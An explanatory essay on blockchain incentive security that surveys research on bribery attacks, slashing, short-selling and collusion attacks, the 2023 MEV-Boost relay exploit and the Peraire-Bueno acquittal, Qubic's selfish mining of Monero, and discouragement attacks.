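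Deciding whom to punish requires much more trust than obtaining one hash, which a friend, an exchange and several websites can all confirm. The community can delete an unpopular person's stake as well as an attacker's, and no rule specifies who belongs to the community or how it decides. In practice, the developers who write the software and the exchanges that list the coins have far more influence than an ordinary user, and some exchanges are also large validators.

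The threat of social recovery deters attackers only if they believe that users would act on it. Chung and Liu-Zhang put the value of all staked ether at roughly $100 billion, so a penalty on a third of it would destroy about $33 billion. Some of that would belong to customers of staking companies, who had no part in the attack.

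## Bribes and the cost of buying a majority

The validators in Chung and Liu-Zhang's attack take part because they expect a share of the proceeds. An outsider can also pay them to take part, possibly for far less than their deposits are worth. With the right kind of promise, the outsider may spend nothing.

### The P + epsilon attack

Take a simple version of the votes that oracles use. The true answer is "No". Voters who side with the majority each receive a reward *P*, say $10, and the others get nothing:

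| | You vote "No" | You vote "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "No" | $10 | $0 |
| Most others vote "Yes" | $0 | $10 |

Voters who expect honesty from one another vote "No". Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, credits Andrew Miller with a way to change their minds. An attacker promises to pay *P* + ε, say $11, to everyone who votes "Yes", but only if "No" wins. The payoffs become:

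| | You vote "No" | You vote "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "No" | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote "Yes" | $0 | $10 |

Voting "Yes" now pays better in both rows. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail should join it, because the attacker has taken on the risk of ending up in the minority. If all voters reason this way, "Yes" wins and the attacker gets the verdict without paying the promised bribes.

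With 99 voters, up to 49 can vote "Yes" and still lose, so the attacker still has to set aside 49 × $11, or $539, but gets it back if "Yes" wins.

Bitcoin mining has the same structure, since a block earns its miner a reward only if its branch wins. The reward was 25 bitcoins when Buterin wrote, so an attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins per block to everyone who mines on the attacker's branch, payable only if that branch loses. Buterin adds that the attacker should double-spend against many merchants at once, so that none has enough at stake to organise resistance. Because miners lock up no deposits, the attacker only has to promise enough to cover the block rewards for the length of the fork, not the price of half the world's mining machines.

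### What the attack assumes

The attack works if voters believe the promise, care only about the payoffs in the table, and do not organise against it.

Making the promise to pay credible is the easiest part of the attack. A smart contract can hold the $539, read the result of the vote and pay whoever qualifies. Without a smart contract, the attacker could use a respected escrow agent. In an ordinary election, a secret ballot protects against vote buying because voters cannot prove how they voted. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that no open system can offer this protection if its users create their own keys, whatever identity checks the designers add. Designers can have an operator collect and count hidden votes, but then resistance to bribery depends on the operator's honesty.

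Some voters may refuse the money. If 50 of the 99 vote "No" regardless, the attack fails and the attacker owes up to $539. An attacker who thinks there is a 10% chance of this expects to lose at most about $54, so a moderate amount of honesty adds only a small expected cost to an attack that would otherwise be free. Buterin suggested that attackers' doubts about how many people would refuse a bribe might explain why proof of work had survived. But he said that if designers can count on altruism, a simple form of proof of stake without penalties is safe too.

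Voters may also care about the verdict itself. DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, rewrote the attack as a game for 99 players, each of whom loses 1 if it succeeds. A reader then pointed out a second equilibrium, in which the truth wins with 50 "No" votes to 49 "Yes" votes. The "Yes" voters get $11 each and have no reason to switch. A "No" voter who switched would change the verdict and cancel the bribe, ending up with $9 instead of $10.

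So voting "Yes" is not a dominant strategy once voters lose something from a false verdict, as DanielVarga conceded. Buterin replied that such an exact balance could not last in a large group, where one confused voter would upset it. He preferred to ask how likely a voter is to be pivotal, that is, to decide the outcome. In DanielVarga's game, voting "No" can be the better choice only if the chance of an exact tie among the other 98 voters is above one half. If each of them tossed a fair coin, that chance would be about 8%, so an attacker has little reason to worry about the second equilibrium.

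Organising against the attack looks more promising. If 50 people vote "No" and 49 vote "Yes", the group collects $1,039, more than half of it from the attacker, compared with $990 if everyone votes "Yes". Voters could aim for this split by each voting "Yes" with a probability of 49%. But a voter who gains by voting "Yes" 49% of the time gains more by doing so every time, so the plan fails. A binding contract that gave each voter a fixed role could prevent this, as long as all 50 "No" voters turned up. Buterin thought someone might invent a working scheme of this kind, but warned designers not to count on it.

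He also considered two changes to the rules. Under one, voters in the next round decide who deserved a reward in this round, so an attacker also has to corrupt every later round. But if the attacker openly pays everyone in a single distant round, voters in the round before it have a reason to cooperate with the attacker, and so on back to the present. Corrupting thousands of rounds then costs little more than corrupting one.

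The other change, which Buterin attributes to Paul Sztorc, requires each voter to put down a large deposit. Voters in the minority lose more of their deposits the closer the vote is, and lose all of them when it is nearly even. With deposits of $1,000, the attacker would have to promise each voter more than $1,010 and set aside about $49,500 instead of $539. This is the more practical remedy, but the attack still costs nothing to anyone who can show that much money.

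### Why many small miners can be cheaper to bribe

The table for miners leaves out the possibility that a successful attack ruins the currency, which would wipe out their future income. Budish had assumed that a briber would have to compensate miners for all of that income. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that this is far too much, because a miner who refuses the bribe loses the same income if the attack succeeds anyway. The briber therefore has to pay only for the part of the loss that depends on the miner's own choice.

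Suppose a miner expects to earn *U* in the future if the currency survives, and *u* during the attack itself. If joining raises the attack's chance of success by δ, then joining costs the miner at most

*u* + δ*U*.

As a rough rule, Newman takes δ to be about the miner's share of the computing power. Say that all miners together expect $1 billion in future income and $10 million during the attack. Full compensation would cost $1.01 billion. Newman's method gives much lower totals, which fall as the number of equal-sized miners rises:

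| Number of miners | Future income of each | Bribe for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $11 million | $110 million |
| 100 | $10 million | $200,000 | $20 million |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $11,000 | $11 million |

A miner with a tenth of the power has a tenth as much to lose and a tenth as much influence on whether the loss happens, so the expected loss is a hundredth as large. The other miners bear the rest of the damage. If everyone is sure that the attack will succeed, δ is zero and the briber only has to replace the income that miners give up during the attack. *Votes as buy orders* describes the same problem in coin-weighted voting, where a voter who sells a vote keeps the whole bribe but bears only a small part of the harm.

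Newman also designs a scheme that doesn't depend on miners' guesses about one another. The briber offers a separate payment for each block, which is large when the outcome is in doubt and close to nothing otherwise. Newman proves that under this scheme, for all miners below a certain size, joining the attack at every block is the only equilibrium that holds at every point in the game.

For Bitcoin, Newman assumes that 60% of the computing power belongs to miners who each hold at most 5% and will take a profitable bribe, and that the other 40% stays honest. An attempt to replace 150 blocks, about a day's worth, would almost certainly succeed and cost about 12,200 bitcoins on average, or $310 million at the time. Full compensation would cost about a million bitcoins under the same assumptions.

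I would not read $310 million as the price of destroying Bitcoin.

The attack would last about five days on average, and because the briber recruits openly, exchanges could stop accepting deposits and users could agree to ignore the new branch. The briber also has to convincingly promise to pay the worst-case amount, about 2.35 million bitcoins, or $60 billion, even though it would almost never fall due. Newman suggests that somebody might insure this risk, but that seems unlikely.

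Large mining pools concentrate computing power, but they do not necessarily make bribery harder. An operator who keeps 1% of a pool's earnings has as little to lose as an independent miner a hundredth of the pool's size. Newman concedes that altruism may prevent bribery attacks, and so may prosecution, since organising one in the United States would probably count as market manipulation. But he says that if a blockchain depends on courts and altruism, its advantage over an ordinary ledger becomes much less clear.

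### Bribes for obedience and bribes for success

Slashing removes most of the discount that Newman found. A validator who signs two conflicting blocks loses the deposit whether or not the attack succeeds, so the briber has to compensate the validator for the whole deposit, however small the validator's influence. Newman says this holds only if the attack is not expected to lower the currency's price.

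Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, work out why the price matters. In their model, an attack succeeds if validators with a third of the stake sign conflicting blocks, and the currency then falls to a lower price. They compare "guided" bribes, which the briber pays for obedience whatever happens, with "effective" bribes, which fall due only if the attack succeeds. Without slashing, and provided that no validator is large enough to cause or prevent an attack alone, the results are:

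| The briber pays | Is honesty by everyone an equilibrium? | Is bribery of everyone an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| For obedience | No | Yes |
| Only if the attack succeeds | Yes | Yes |

If everyone else is honest, one validator can accept a guided bribe without causing any damage, so it keeps both the bribe and the full value of its coins. An effective bribe would pay that validator nothing. If everyone else has accepted, the price will fall anyway, so a validator that refuses either kind of bribe only loses the payment. Guided bribes also have equilibria in which the validators who accept together hold just under a third of the stake. The attack then fails, and no other validator accepts, because one more acceptance would make the attack succeed and that validator would lose more from the fall in price than the bribe is worth.

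Slashing makes universal honesty an equilibrium under guided bribes too, as long as no validator's bribe exceeds its deposit. But the attack remains an equilibrium if each bribe exceeds what the deposit will be worth *after* the attack. Suppose a validator has deposited coins worth $64,000, the briber offers $10,000, and a successful attack would cut the coin's price by 90%. The validator will refuse if it expects the others to be honest, because it would lose $64,000, but accept if it expects the attack to succeed, because it would then lose only $6,400. If the price would fall by only 10%, the deposit would still be worth $57,600 after the attack, and the validator would refuse the bribe whatever it expected the others to do.

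A more destructive attack is therefore cheaper to sustain, and if the price falls to zero, slashing deters no one. This undermines the hope that fear of a collapse and fear of slashing will reinforce each other.

Karakostas and colleagues also show that if the total budget for bribes is below a third of all deposits, there is an equilibrium in which the attack fails, however the briber divides the money. In January 2024 that limit was $21.5 billion for Ethereum and $216 million for Tezos, a smaller proof-of-stake network. A budget below the limit does not rule out the equilibrium in which the attack succeeds. The result also applies only to offences that a program can prove, so slashing does not protect against bribes to censor a transaction.

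### Bribes that slashing cannot reach

In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) looked for what a briber could buy from Ethereum's validators without asking them to commit a punishable offence. They dispute the common belief that attacking Ethereum must cost as much as its validators have staked.

The cheapest votes to buy are those against a block that has just appeared. An attacker who is due to propose the next two blocks pays validators to vote for the previous block, then builds on it. A validator who accepts gives up only the reward for one vote, so the bribes total less than 0.09 ether, about $334 at the time. By the researchers' formula, an attacker with 5% of the stake succeeds if about 51% of the other validators' stake is open to bribery. Controlling the order of transactions in a single block can be worth far more than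 $334. But the attack can replace only a recent block that is not yet final, so a merchant who waits for finality loses nothing.

A briber could also pay validators to leave, which increases the share of those who stay. The largest staking organisation, Lido, had about 23.9% of the stake. To reach 33%, enough to threaten the network's liveness, it would have to persuade about 318,000 validators to leave. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues put the necessary bribe at 9.23 ether each, roughly what a validator would earn over nine years after discounting at 8% a year. They found that the extra staking income would never cover the total of about 2.9 million ether, so only a briber with some outside source of profit would try.

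The estimate of 9.23 ether is probably too high, because departing validators get their deposits back and can earn a return on them elsewhere. But a validator could take the bribe and rejoin under a new name. The departures would also take almost six months at the current limit on withdrawals, and new validators could join during that time.

Third, validators can sell influence over the random numbers that determine who will propose future blocks. A validator with one of the last turns in an epoch can change these numbers by withholding its block, and could auction the choice of whether to do so. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest countermeasures including finalising each block almost at once, paying informers and making departing validators wait longer for their money. Higher rewards for honest voting would raise the price of every bribe, but users would have to fund those rewards.

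### Making silence expensive

A briber is in a much weaker position when a single honest report can defeat the attack. In the alarm system that Mouallem, Eyal and colleagues designed, each silent checker pays a penalty λ to those who report, so the cost of silencing all *n* checkers grows with *n*² instead of *n*. With 100 checkers and a penalty of $10,000 each, silencing them all costs $99 million, although the penalties total only $1 million.

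The reason is that any checker could be the only one to report. A bribe of up to λ achieves nothing, and one above λ(*n* − 1) always works, because no checker can earn more than that by reporting. In between, it is not stable for all the checkers to report or for all of them to stay silent. If all report, there are no penalties to share, so one could do better by taking the bribe and paying λ. If all stay silent, one could report and collect *n* − 1 penalties. They may therefore randomise in equilibrium.

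Let *Q* be the probability that nobody reports, and *G* the attacker's gain if that happens. A checker who sometimes stays silent must receive a bribe of at least λ(*n* − 1) multiplied by the probability that all the others stay silent. Multiplying this by the checker's own probability of silence, and adding up over all *n* checkers, gives expected bribes of at least λ*n*(*n* − 1)*Q*. The attacker's average profit is therefore at most

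(*G* − λ*n*(*n* − 1))*Q*,

so bribery does not pay unless *G* is greater than λ*n*(*n* − 1).

The P + epsilon trick would not work here either. Suppose the attacker promised to pay silent checkers only if somebody raised the alarm. If everyone stayed silent, the attacker would pay nothing, and any one checker could collect all the others' penalties by reporting. In a majority vote, a lone honest voter gets nothing because the majority decides what is true. The alarm system needs a program or an outside committee that can confirm a lone checker's report, so it cannot replace a vote on a question that nobody else can settle.

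The checkers' choices must also stay hidden until it is too late to react. Ordinary encryption is not enough, because a briber can pay some checkers to reveal their keys early and use those keys as proof when bargaining with the rest. Mouallem and colleagues describe an attack of this kind whose cost grows only as *n* log *n*. Their solution is tamper-resistant hardware that keeps a checker's choice secret until the blockchain has added enough blocks, which requires trusting the manufacturer. The Ethereum Foundation's *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (2015) proposes a different deterrent, a compulsory side game in which anyone who reveals a vote early risks betrayal by the person they told and cannot prove who betrayed them.

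Checkers can instead take turns, which requires no special hardware but halves the cost of bribing them all to stay silent. The first checker to report collects the penalties of everyone who stayed silent before, so early checkers have less to gain from reporting and are cheap to bribe. An attacker who needed a delay of only ten turns could buy it for roughly half a million dollars.

### Coordination and collusion

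Bribery and the defences against it both depend on coordination. *Linkpost Vitalik Buterin on Nathan Schneider on the limits* quotes Buterin as saying that more coordination between two people can only be good, but that among three the wrong kind can do harm. Suppose three people divide $90 by majority vote. If they agree on $30 each, two of them can take $45 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of the two $60 and keep $30. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by changing it, so no agreement is stable.

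In *Coordination, good and bad*, Buterin (2020) argues that a rule against collusion is hard to write because colluders often do the same things as people acting independently. A vote for a proposal looks the same whether the voter likes the proposal or took money to support it. Designers therefore have to look at what people stand to gain as well as what they do.

Buterin regards decentralisation as a defence because a conspiracy among many people has to overcome more scruples and disagreements, and any member may defect. Newman's result concerns a different kind of attacker, so it need not contradict this argument. Many small miners would find it hard to organise an attack among themselves, but each could accept an outside briber's public offer without negotiating with anyone.

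When a corrupt majority forms, Buterin proposes that the minority leave and continue with its own version of the ledger. Its members have to find one another, agree on which blocks to ignore and trust that enough others will follow, much as the attackers did.

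## Gains from outside the mechanism

A briber pays for an attack only if it brings in more than the bribes cost, but the proceeds can come from outside the ledger under attack. A designer can estimate how much a cheat could take from a contract or recover by reversing payments, and set the deposit above that. The fifth premise is that the cheat has nothing else to gain. Ford and Böhme argue that the designer of an open system can never be sure of this.

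### Betting against the system

Someone who expects a currency to lose value can sell it short. The seller borrows 1,000 coins, sells them at $100 each for $100,000, and has to return 1,000 coins later. If the price has fallen to $60, buying them back costs $60,000 and the seller keeps $40,000. If it has risen to $140, the seller loses $40,000. A futures contract can produce the same result without anyone borrowing coins.

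A person who can make the price fall can add this profit to the gain from cheating. If *X* is the size of the short position and *f* the fraction by which the price falls, the deposit inequality becomes

*pD* ≥ *G* + *fX*,

where *G* now stands only for the gains the designer counted. Suppose a penalty is certain. A $100,000 deposit then exceeds a $20,000 gain by $80,000. But if news of the attack would lower the price by 20%, a short position of more than $400,000 makes the attack profitable. The attacker can hold this position on an ordinary exchange or on another blockchain, where the mechanism's software cannot find it.

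Even a smaller short position weakens the system's defences. Validators and miners who own coins are supposed to fear a collapse in the price, but one who owns $100,000 worth and sells $100,000 worth short neither gains nor loses when the price changes.

Ford and Böhme's argument has three premises. Anyone can join the system anonymously, so its users cannot expect the police to find an attacker. The system does not control most of the world's wealth, so somebody outside can raise or borrow as much money as it contains. And it relies on participants not taking some action that would visibly disrupt it, such as signing conflicting blocks at a loss. An attacker can therefore join, behave well while acquiring enough computing power or stake, gradually build a short position, and then take that action. The attacker looks Byzantine to the system's designers but is rational once the short position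 is counted.

The attack can be profitable even if it often fails. Suppose traders see a 1% chance of a failure that would halve the price, and the attacker can raise that chance to 30%. On a $1 million short position, the attacker's expected gain is about $150,000, while the traders on the other side estimated their expected loss at $5,000.

Ford and Böhme conclude that a system secure only against rational participants is insecure, and that its designers might as well have prepared for Byzantine ones.

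### How large a bet would have to be

Most wealth is held outside cryptocurrencies. The price ticker on CoinLab's *Judge acquits Peraire-Bueno brothers in $25M Ethereum MEV case* (2026) showed a total value for all cryptocurrencies of $2.23 trillion in November 2026, about 2% of annual world economic output.

However, an attacker who bets against a coin needs other traders to take the other side, and can win only what they lose. Validators who signed conflicting blocks with a third of Ethereum's stake would forfeit 14.6 million ether, worth about $26.6 billion at CoinLab's price of $1,823. If the attack cut the price by 40%, they would need a short position of about $67 billion, more than four fifths of the value of all staked ether, to recover their loss. A bet of this size looks impractical, because the traders on the other side would have to lose $26.6 billion and actually pay it. Futures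 traders usually put up only a fraction of a contract's value as collateral.

The case of Bitcoin is less clear-cut. Budish valued all its mining machines at about $12.5 billion and estimated that a 40% fall in miners' rewards could make them worthless. An attacker who bought an equal number of machines would need a short position of about $31 billion, or 2.4% of the value of all bitcoins, to recover their cost from a 40% fall in bitcoin's price. Finding that many machines for sale would probably be harder than opening the short position.

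A modest bet on a falling price could cover the cost of attacking a small currency. Replacing 3,700 blocks of Ethereum Classic in August 2020 cost roughly $90,000 in mining, and four days later the price was about 2% lower. A short position of $4.5 million would have covered the cost. But cryptocurrency prices often move by 2% for other reasons, so the attack may not have caused the fall, and the bet could just as easily have lost money.

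The most exposed currencies are therefore cheap to attack but popular enough for traders to offer large contracts on them. Ford and Böhme expect such markets to develop as a currency grows, so a system may be safe only until the contracts are large enough to make an attack profitable. But growth also makes an attack more expensive, and they do not show which effect is stronger.

### Objections and exceptions

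Holding a short position is risky and costs money. The attacker has to put up collateral while preparing the attack, and if the collateral is 10% of the position, a 10% rise in the price wipes out the collateral. Selling a large amount quickly pushes the price down before the attack and reduces the profit. The bet also depends on other traders believing that the system is safe. If Ford and Böhme persuaded everyone that it isn't, nobody would take the other side at the current price.

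Traders are also easier to identify than miners. Large regulated exchanges verify their customers' identities, and a very large bet placed just before an attack would interest investigators. Ford and Böhme's attacker avoids this by trading through smart contracts on a second blockchain. But anyone can watch positions grow on that blockchain, and the attacker needs a market that is both anonymous and large.

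Even if all three premises hold, they show only that a large enough bet would pay for an attack, not that anyone could place one that large. Forcing an attacker to risk $26.6 billion instead of $90,000 provides some protection, so Ford and Böhme go too far when they call rationality assumptions useless. Their alternative, a design that withstands Byzantine participants, has a similar weakness. It still needs more than half or two thirds of the voting power to be honest, and an outsider can pay participants to be dishonest unless enough of them refuse the money.

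Ford and Böhme describe the argument as a rough sketch and give exceptions. It does not apply to a closed group whose members know one another's identities and can sue for damages. It need not apply to a national currency open only to citizens with verified identities, because the police could find a culprit. It also does not apply if people need rewards only as a reason to join and most of them then behave honestly, but such a system relies on their honesty rather than on the rewards.

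### A contract to coordinate the attack

Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, including Ford, developed a formal version of the attack in *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023). They objected that the original relied on financial instruments that did not exist or were not well established. That objection was already doubtful for bitcoin, which traders could short through futures on regulated American exchanges from 2017. In the formal version, the attacker needs only a smart contract on a second blockchain and does not have to place a bet.

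The attacker, called the magnate, puts a reward into the contract and names a payment to reverse. Miners or validators join by posting deposits. If the members together hold more than the necessary share of voting power, the contract orders them to attack. A member who disobeys an order loses their deposit. If the attack succeeds, each member who took part gets their deposit back and a share of the reward in proportion to their voting power. If too few join before a deadline, everyone gets their deposit back.

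Suppose a participant earns 10 by following the rules, 12 in a successful attack, nothing by staying honest while the others attack, and loses 5 by attacking alone. The payoffs are:

| | Most voting power stays honest | Most voting power attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules | 10 | 0 |
| Attack without the contract | −5 | 12 |
| Join the contract | 10 | 12 |

Without the contract, honesty by everyone is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a participant who attacks while the others are honest does worse than by following the rules. With the contract, joining is never worse than honesty and sometimes better. Zhang and colleagues prove that everyone joining is then a strict equilibrium. Honesty by everyone is still an equilibrium but no longer strict, because participants can join one at a time without losing anything.

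The deposit has to be large enough that nobody gains by joining and then disobeying. It is sufficient if, for every participant,

deposit > reward in a successful attack + the larger of |payoff from attacking alone| and |payoff from staying honest during an attack|.

In the example, that means more than 12 + 5 = 17. Members can afford a large deposit because they expect to get it back.

The contract resembles the declarations that Chung and Liu-Zhang later proposed, and has the same gap. The model assumes that every member earns more from the attack than from honesty, but a fall in the currency's price could easily cost a member more than they would gain from a share of one double-spend. Zhang and colleagues knew of no such attack on a major cryptocurrency, and they list this potential loss as a possible reason, along with altruism and the difficulty of telling every participant about the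 contract. Short positions would help by compensating members for the fall.

The conspirators also need a second blockchain and a source that reports events to it. Neither can depend on rational participants, because somebody could bribe them too. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a network that tolerates a third of its members being faulty, and trusted hardware. They conclude that a secure blockchain needs participants who stay honest even at a loss, or police who can prosecute those who don't.

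### The value of transaction order

Whoever orders the transactions in a block can profit from the order they choose without breaking the ledger's rules. Many tokens trade through a program that holds a pool of two currencies and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool contains 100 tokens and $10,000. A customer who pays in $1,000 raises the dollar amount to $11,000, so the token amount must fall to 90.9, and the customer receives 9.1 tokens.

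Suppose a trading bot sees the customer's order before it reaches the ledger and buys first, paying $1,000 for 9.1 tokens. The customer's $1,000 then buys only 7.6. The bot immediately sells its 9.1 tokens back to the pool for $1,180, making $180 at the customer's expense. Traders call this a sandwich attack, and they call any profit from the ordering of transactions maximal extractable value, or MEV. The bot needs its trades to be directly before and after the customer's, so it will pay for those positions.

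Most Ethereum validators sell the right to order the transactions in their blocks through a program called MEV-Boost. Specialised builders assemble blocks and send them to a relay, which shows the validator only a block's header, a short summary. The relay reveals the contents only after the validator has committed to the block by signing the header. A validator that saw the contents earlier could copy the profitable trades and discard the rest.

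*Post mortem*, by Flashbots, which maintained the relay software, describes how an attacker defeated this arrangement in April 2023. The attacker had registered a validator in March. When the validator's turn to propose a block came, the attacker sent out trades that would accept any price as bait, eight of them according to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026). Several bots prepared sandwiches around these trades, and a builder put the sandwiches into a block.

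The attacker then signed a header in which two fields were set to zero. The relay checked the signature but not the fields, and tried to publish the block. Ethereum's computers rejected the block as invalid, but the relay still sent its contents to the attacker. The attacker took the bots' opening purchases, put other trades after them, and published the resulting block. In one example prosecutors later presented, a bot had paid $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25, expecting to sell them at a profit moments later. Normally the attacker's block would have had to race against the relay's, but the relay's was invalid.

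The attacker faced Ethereum's old slashing penalty of about 1 ether for signing two different blocks, plus later fines that eth2book's *Part 2* puts at up to 0.08 ether. Ether traded at about $1,800, so the total was less than $2,000. Flashbots estimated the attacker's gain at $20 million, and prosecutors estimated it at $25 million. Even if Ethereum had confiscated the validator's whole deposit of 32 ether, the loss would have been under $58,000.

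Sigma Prime's *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC*, which disclosed another way to carry out such an attack, states that the profit has to exceed the slashing penalty for the attack to work. No fixed deposit can prevent this, because a block's value depends on what strangers put into it, and baiting them can raise that value by millions. Under the current rules, an isolated offender would lose only about $106 at CoinLab's price.

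Ethereum's developers have mostly tried to remove the gain instead of increasing the penalty. Within hours, they patched the relays to reveal a block's contents only after successfully publishing the block, so a validator who signs twice has to overtake a block that is already spreading. *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS* (D'Amato and Neuder, 2023) examines how such double-signing might still work. *Why enshrine Proposer-Builder Separation?* proposes building the sale of blocks into Ethereum itself. A contributor to the discussion of that proposal argued that voters could refuse to support a block from a proposer they had seen signing twice, so that the offender would pay the penalty and gain nothing.

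Even after the patch, a validator could learn a block's contents by requesting it so late that the validator missed its own turn. Relays responded by refusing requests made more than two seconds into the turn, then extended the limit to three seconds after honest validators began missing their turns. Flashbots points out that a relay cannot distinguish a slow validator from a dishonest one.

### The case against the Peraire-Bueno brothers

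In May 2024, American prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering over the April 2023 trades (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*). The defence argued that the trades were a legitimate strategy. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025.

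On 16 November 2026, the judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted both brothers of all charges, and there will be no retrial. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the person who receives it. Chowdhary reports her finding that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", since the relay never checked them. The money laundering charge depended on the fraud charges, so it failed too.

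Clarke did not rule that such trades are legal. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report, quotes her as saying the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral" or whether it violated laws prosecutors had not invoked. A prosecutor might succeed with a different charge or with evidence that somebody had relied on a lie.

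Ford and Böhme's first premise was that police were unlikely to find a clever attacker in an anonymous system, but investigators in this case identified suspects in about a year. The character of the system protected the defendants. Clarke called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and noted that it lacked the safeguards of a regulated market. A designer who hopes that the law will deter what deposits cannot may therefore need to publish rules that a court can apply, which would bring back some of the dependence on courts that such systems were supposed to avoid.

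### Paying miners in another currency

In August 2025, a blockchain network called Qubic began directing its participants' computers to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for private payments. Qubic sold the Monero it earned and said it used the proceeds to pay miners a bonus and to buy and destroy its own tokens, which tends to raise their price. It announced a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining, which means holding back new blocks so that rivals waste their work.

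With such bonuses, a miner's income no longer depends only on what the mined currency pays. Suppose honest mining earns $100 and taking part in an attack earns $96. A $5 bonus from the other currency makes the attack more profitable for the miner, and whoever funds the bonus bears the loss. Budish's equations for the cost of an attack include only Monero's own rewards.

Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, measured Qubic's share of Monero blocks. Because Monero hides who receives a block's reward, they combined records from Monero nodes, the instructions Qubic sent to its miners, and blocks that Monero users had identified by monitoring Qubic's network. They checked the results against keys that Qubic released after each week. They attributed 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks from August to mid-October to Qubic, or 23.4%. Qubic's share approached or briefly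 exceeded 50% in a few hours but never reached 51% over a whole day, so it did not achieve the lasting majority it had announced.

The campaign did disrupt Monero. More blocks ended up on abandoned branches, and some of those branches were several blocks long, while at other times they were almost always one block long. But Qubic did not profit from this in Monero. In ten periods when it appeared to be holding back blocks, it had 28.3% of the computing power on average. It lost nearly all the races in which honest miners had a choice, so γ was close to zero, and Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts a 24.6% share of the surviving blocks. Qubic got 25.8%, slightly more than the formula predicts but less than it would have got by mining honestly.

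Qubic received 11,045 blocks over the whole sequence, 4.0% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have received by mining honestly instead of selfishly. Lee and Kim estimate that the total includes about 462 extra blocks gained between the ten periods, because Monero's software makes mining easier when blocks arrive slowly and adjusts much faster than Bitcoin's.

The financial loss was very small. Monero pays 0.6 coins per block, so 460 blocks were worth about $80,000 at the coin's price when the campaign ended. That excludes the bonuses and the expense of running the operation, but it is a low price for worldwide publicity. Some of the loss came from carelessness. At eleven points in the chain, Qubic's miners produced two competing blocks on the same earlier block, which wastes work under any strategy.

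Kroll and colleagues used the term "Goldfinger attack" for an attack meant to weaken a currency, after the James Bond villain who plans to make America's gold worthless. Qubic's slogans suggested a similar aim, but the prices give no sign that it worked. Monero ended the period 1.0% lower, and Qubic's own token fell 43.2%. Lee and Kim leave open whether the attention was worth the cost, because prices alone can't show what the token would have done without the campaign. Qubic's campaign shows that outside money can bring in enough computing power to disrupt a currency, but not that doing so is profitable.

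Monero's users also fought back by reconstructing Qubic's hidden blocks from its network traffic and trying to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later by leaving transactions out of the data it shared, so that outsiders could not complete a block in time. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the users' efforts reduced Qubic's earnings.

### Losing money to drive out rivals

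A validator's gain can also come after the period that the designer considered. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes validators who accept a loss now to make others leave, so that those who remain earn more later.

He measures such attacks by their griefing factor, the number of dollars that other participants lose for each dollar the attacker gives up. Suppose 100 equal validators share $10,000 a day. Under the simplest rule, each validator whose vote appears on the ledger gets $100, so a group with a majority could ignore everyone else's votes at no cost, and the griefing factor is infinite. Ethereum's rule of scaling everyone's reward by the fraction who voted makes the group share the damage. If one vote is missing, the other 99 validators get $99 each. Treating exactly half the validators as enough to control the ledger, the results are:

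| Action | Attacker loses | Others lose | Griefing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 validators censor 1 | $50 | $149 | 2.98 |
| 50 validators censor the other 50 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 2 |
| 1 validator goes offline | $100 | $99 | 0.99 |
| 50 validators go offline | $5,000 | $2,500 | 0.5 |

Every attack in the table loses money if nobody leaves. Whether it pays once people do leave depends on how rewards respond. Let the reward per validator be proportional to *N*^(−*a*), where *N* is the number of validators. If *a* is 0, each earns a fixed return however many there are. If *a* is 1, they divide a fixed total. Let the reward needed to attract *N* validators be proportional to *N*^*s*. When a small attack reduces the victims' rewards, some validators leave, and everyone who stays recovers a fraction *a*/(*s* + *a*) of the victims' original loss. With a griefing factor *g*, the attacker initially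 lost only 1/*g* as much as the victims, so the attack is profitable when

*a*/(*s* + *a*) > 1/*g*.

With *g* = 3 and *s* = 1, each $3 that a victim loses at first leads to these results:

| Reward rule | Everyone recovers | Attacker's net result | Victim's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed return for each validator (*a* = 0) | $0 | −$1 | −$3 |
| Total grows with the square root of *N* (*a* = ½) | $1 | $0 | −$2 |
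| Fixed total (*a* = 1) | $1.50 | +$0.50 | −$1.50 |

Ethereum issues new coins under the square-root rule, which in this example only just prevents a profit from driving validators away. But transaction fees behave like a fixed total, because users pay about the same however many validators share the fees. So the more validators earn from fees and from selling the order of transactions, the more profitable it is to drive some of them away.

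An attack that drives out all the rivals is more dangerous, because the attacker can then stop attacking. Suppose the total is fixed at $10,000 a day and 50 validators censor the other 50. The attacker's income falls from $5,000 to $2,500 a day. If the victims all leave after 30 days, the attacker has lost $75,000. It then collects the whole $10,000 a day, so it recovers the loss in 15 days and earns an extra $5,000 a day after that. It could also withdraw all but one of its own validators and rewrite later blocks while risking only one deposit. Blocks that became final before the others left would still be expensive to reverse.

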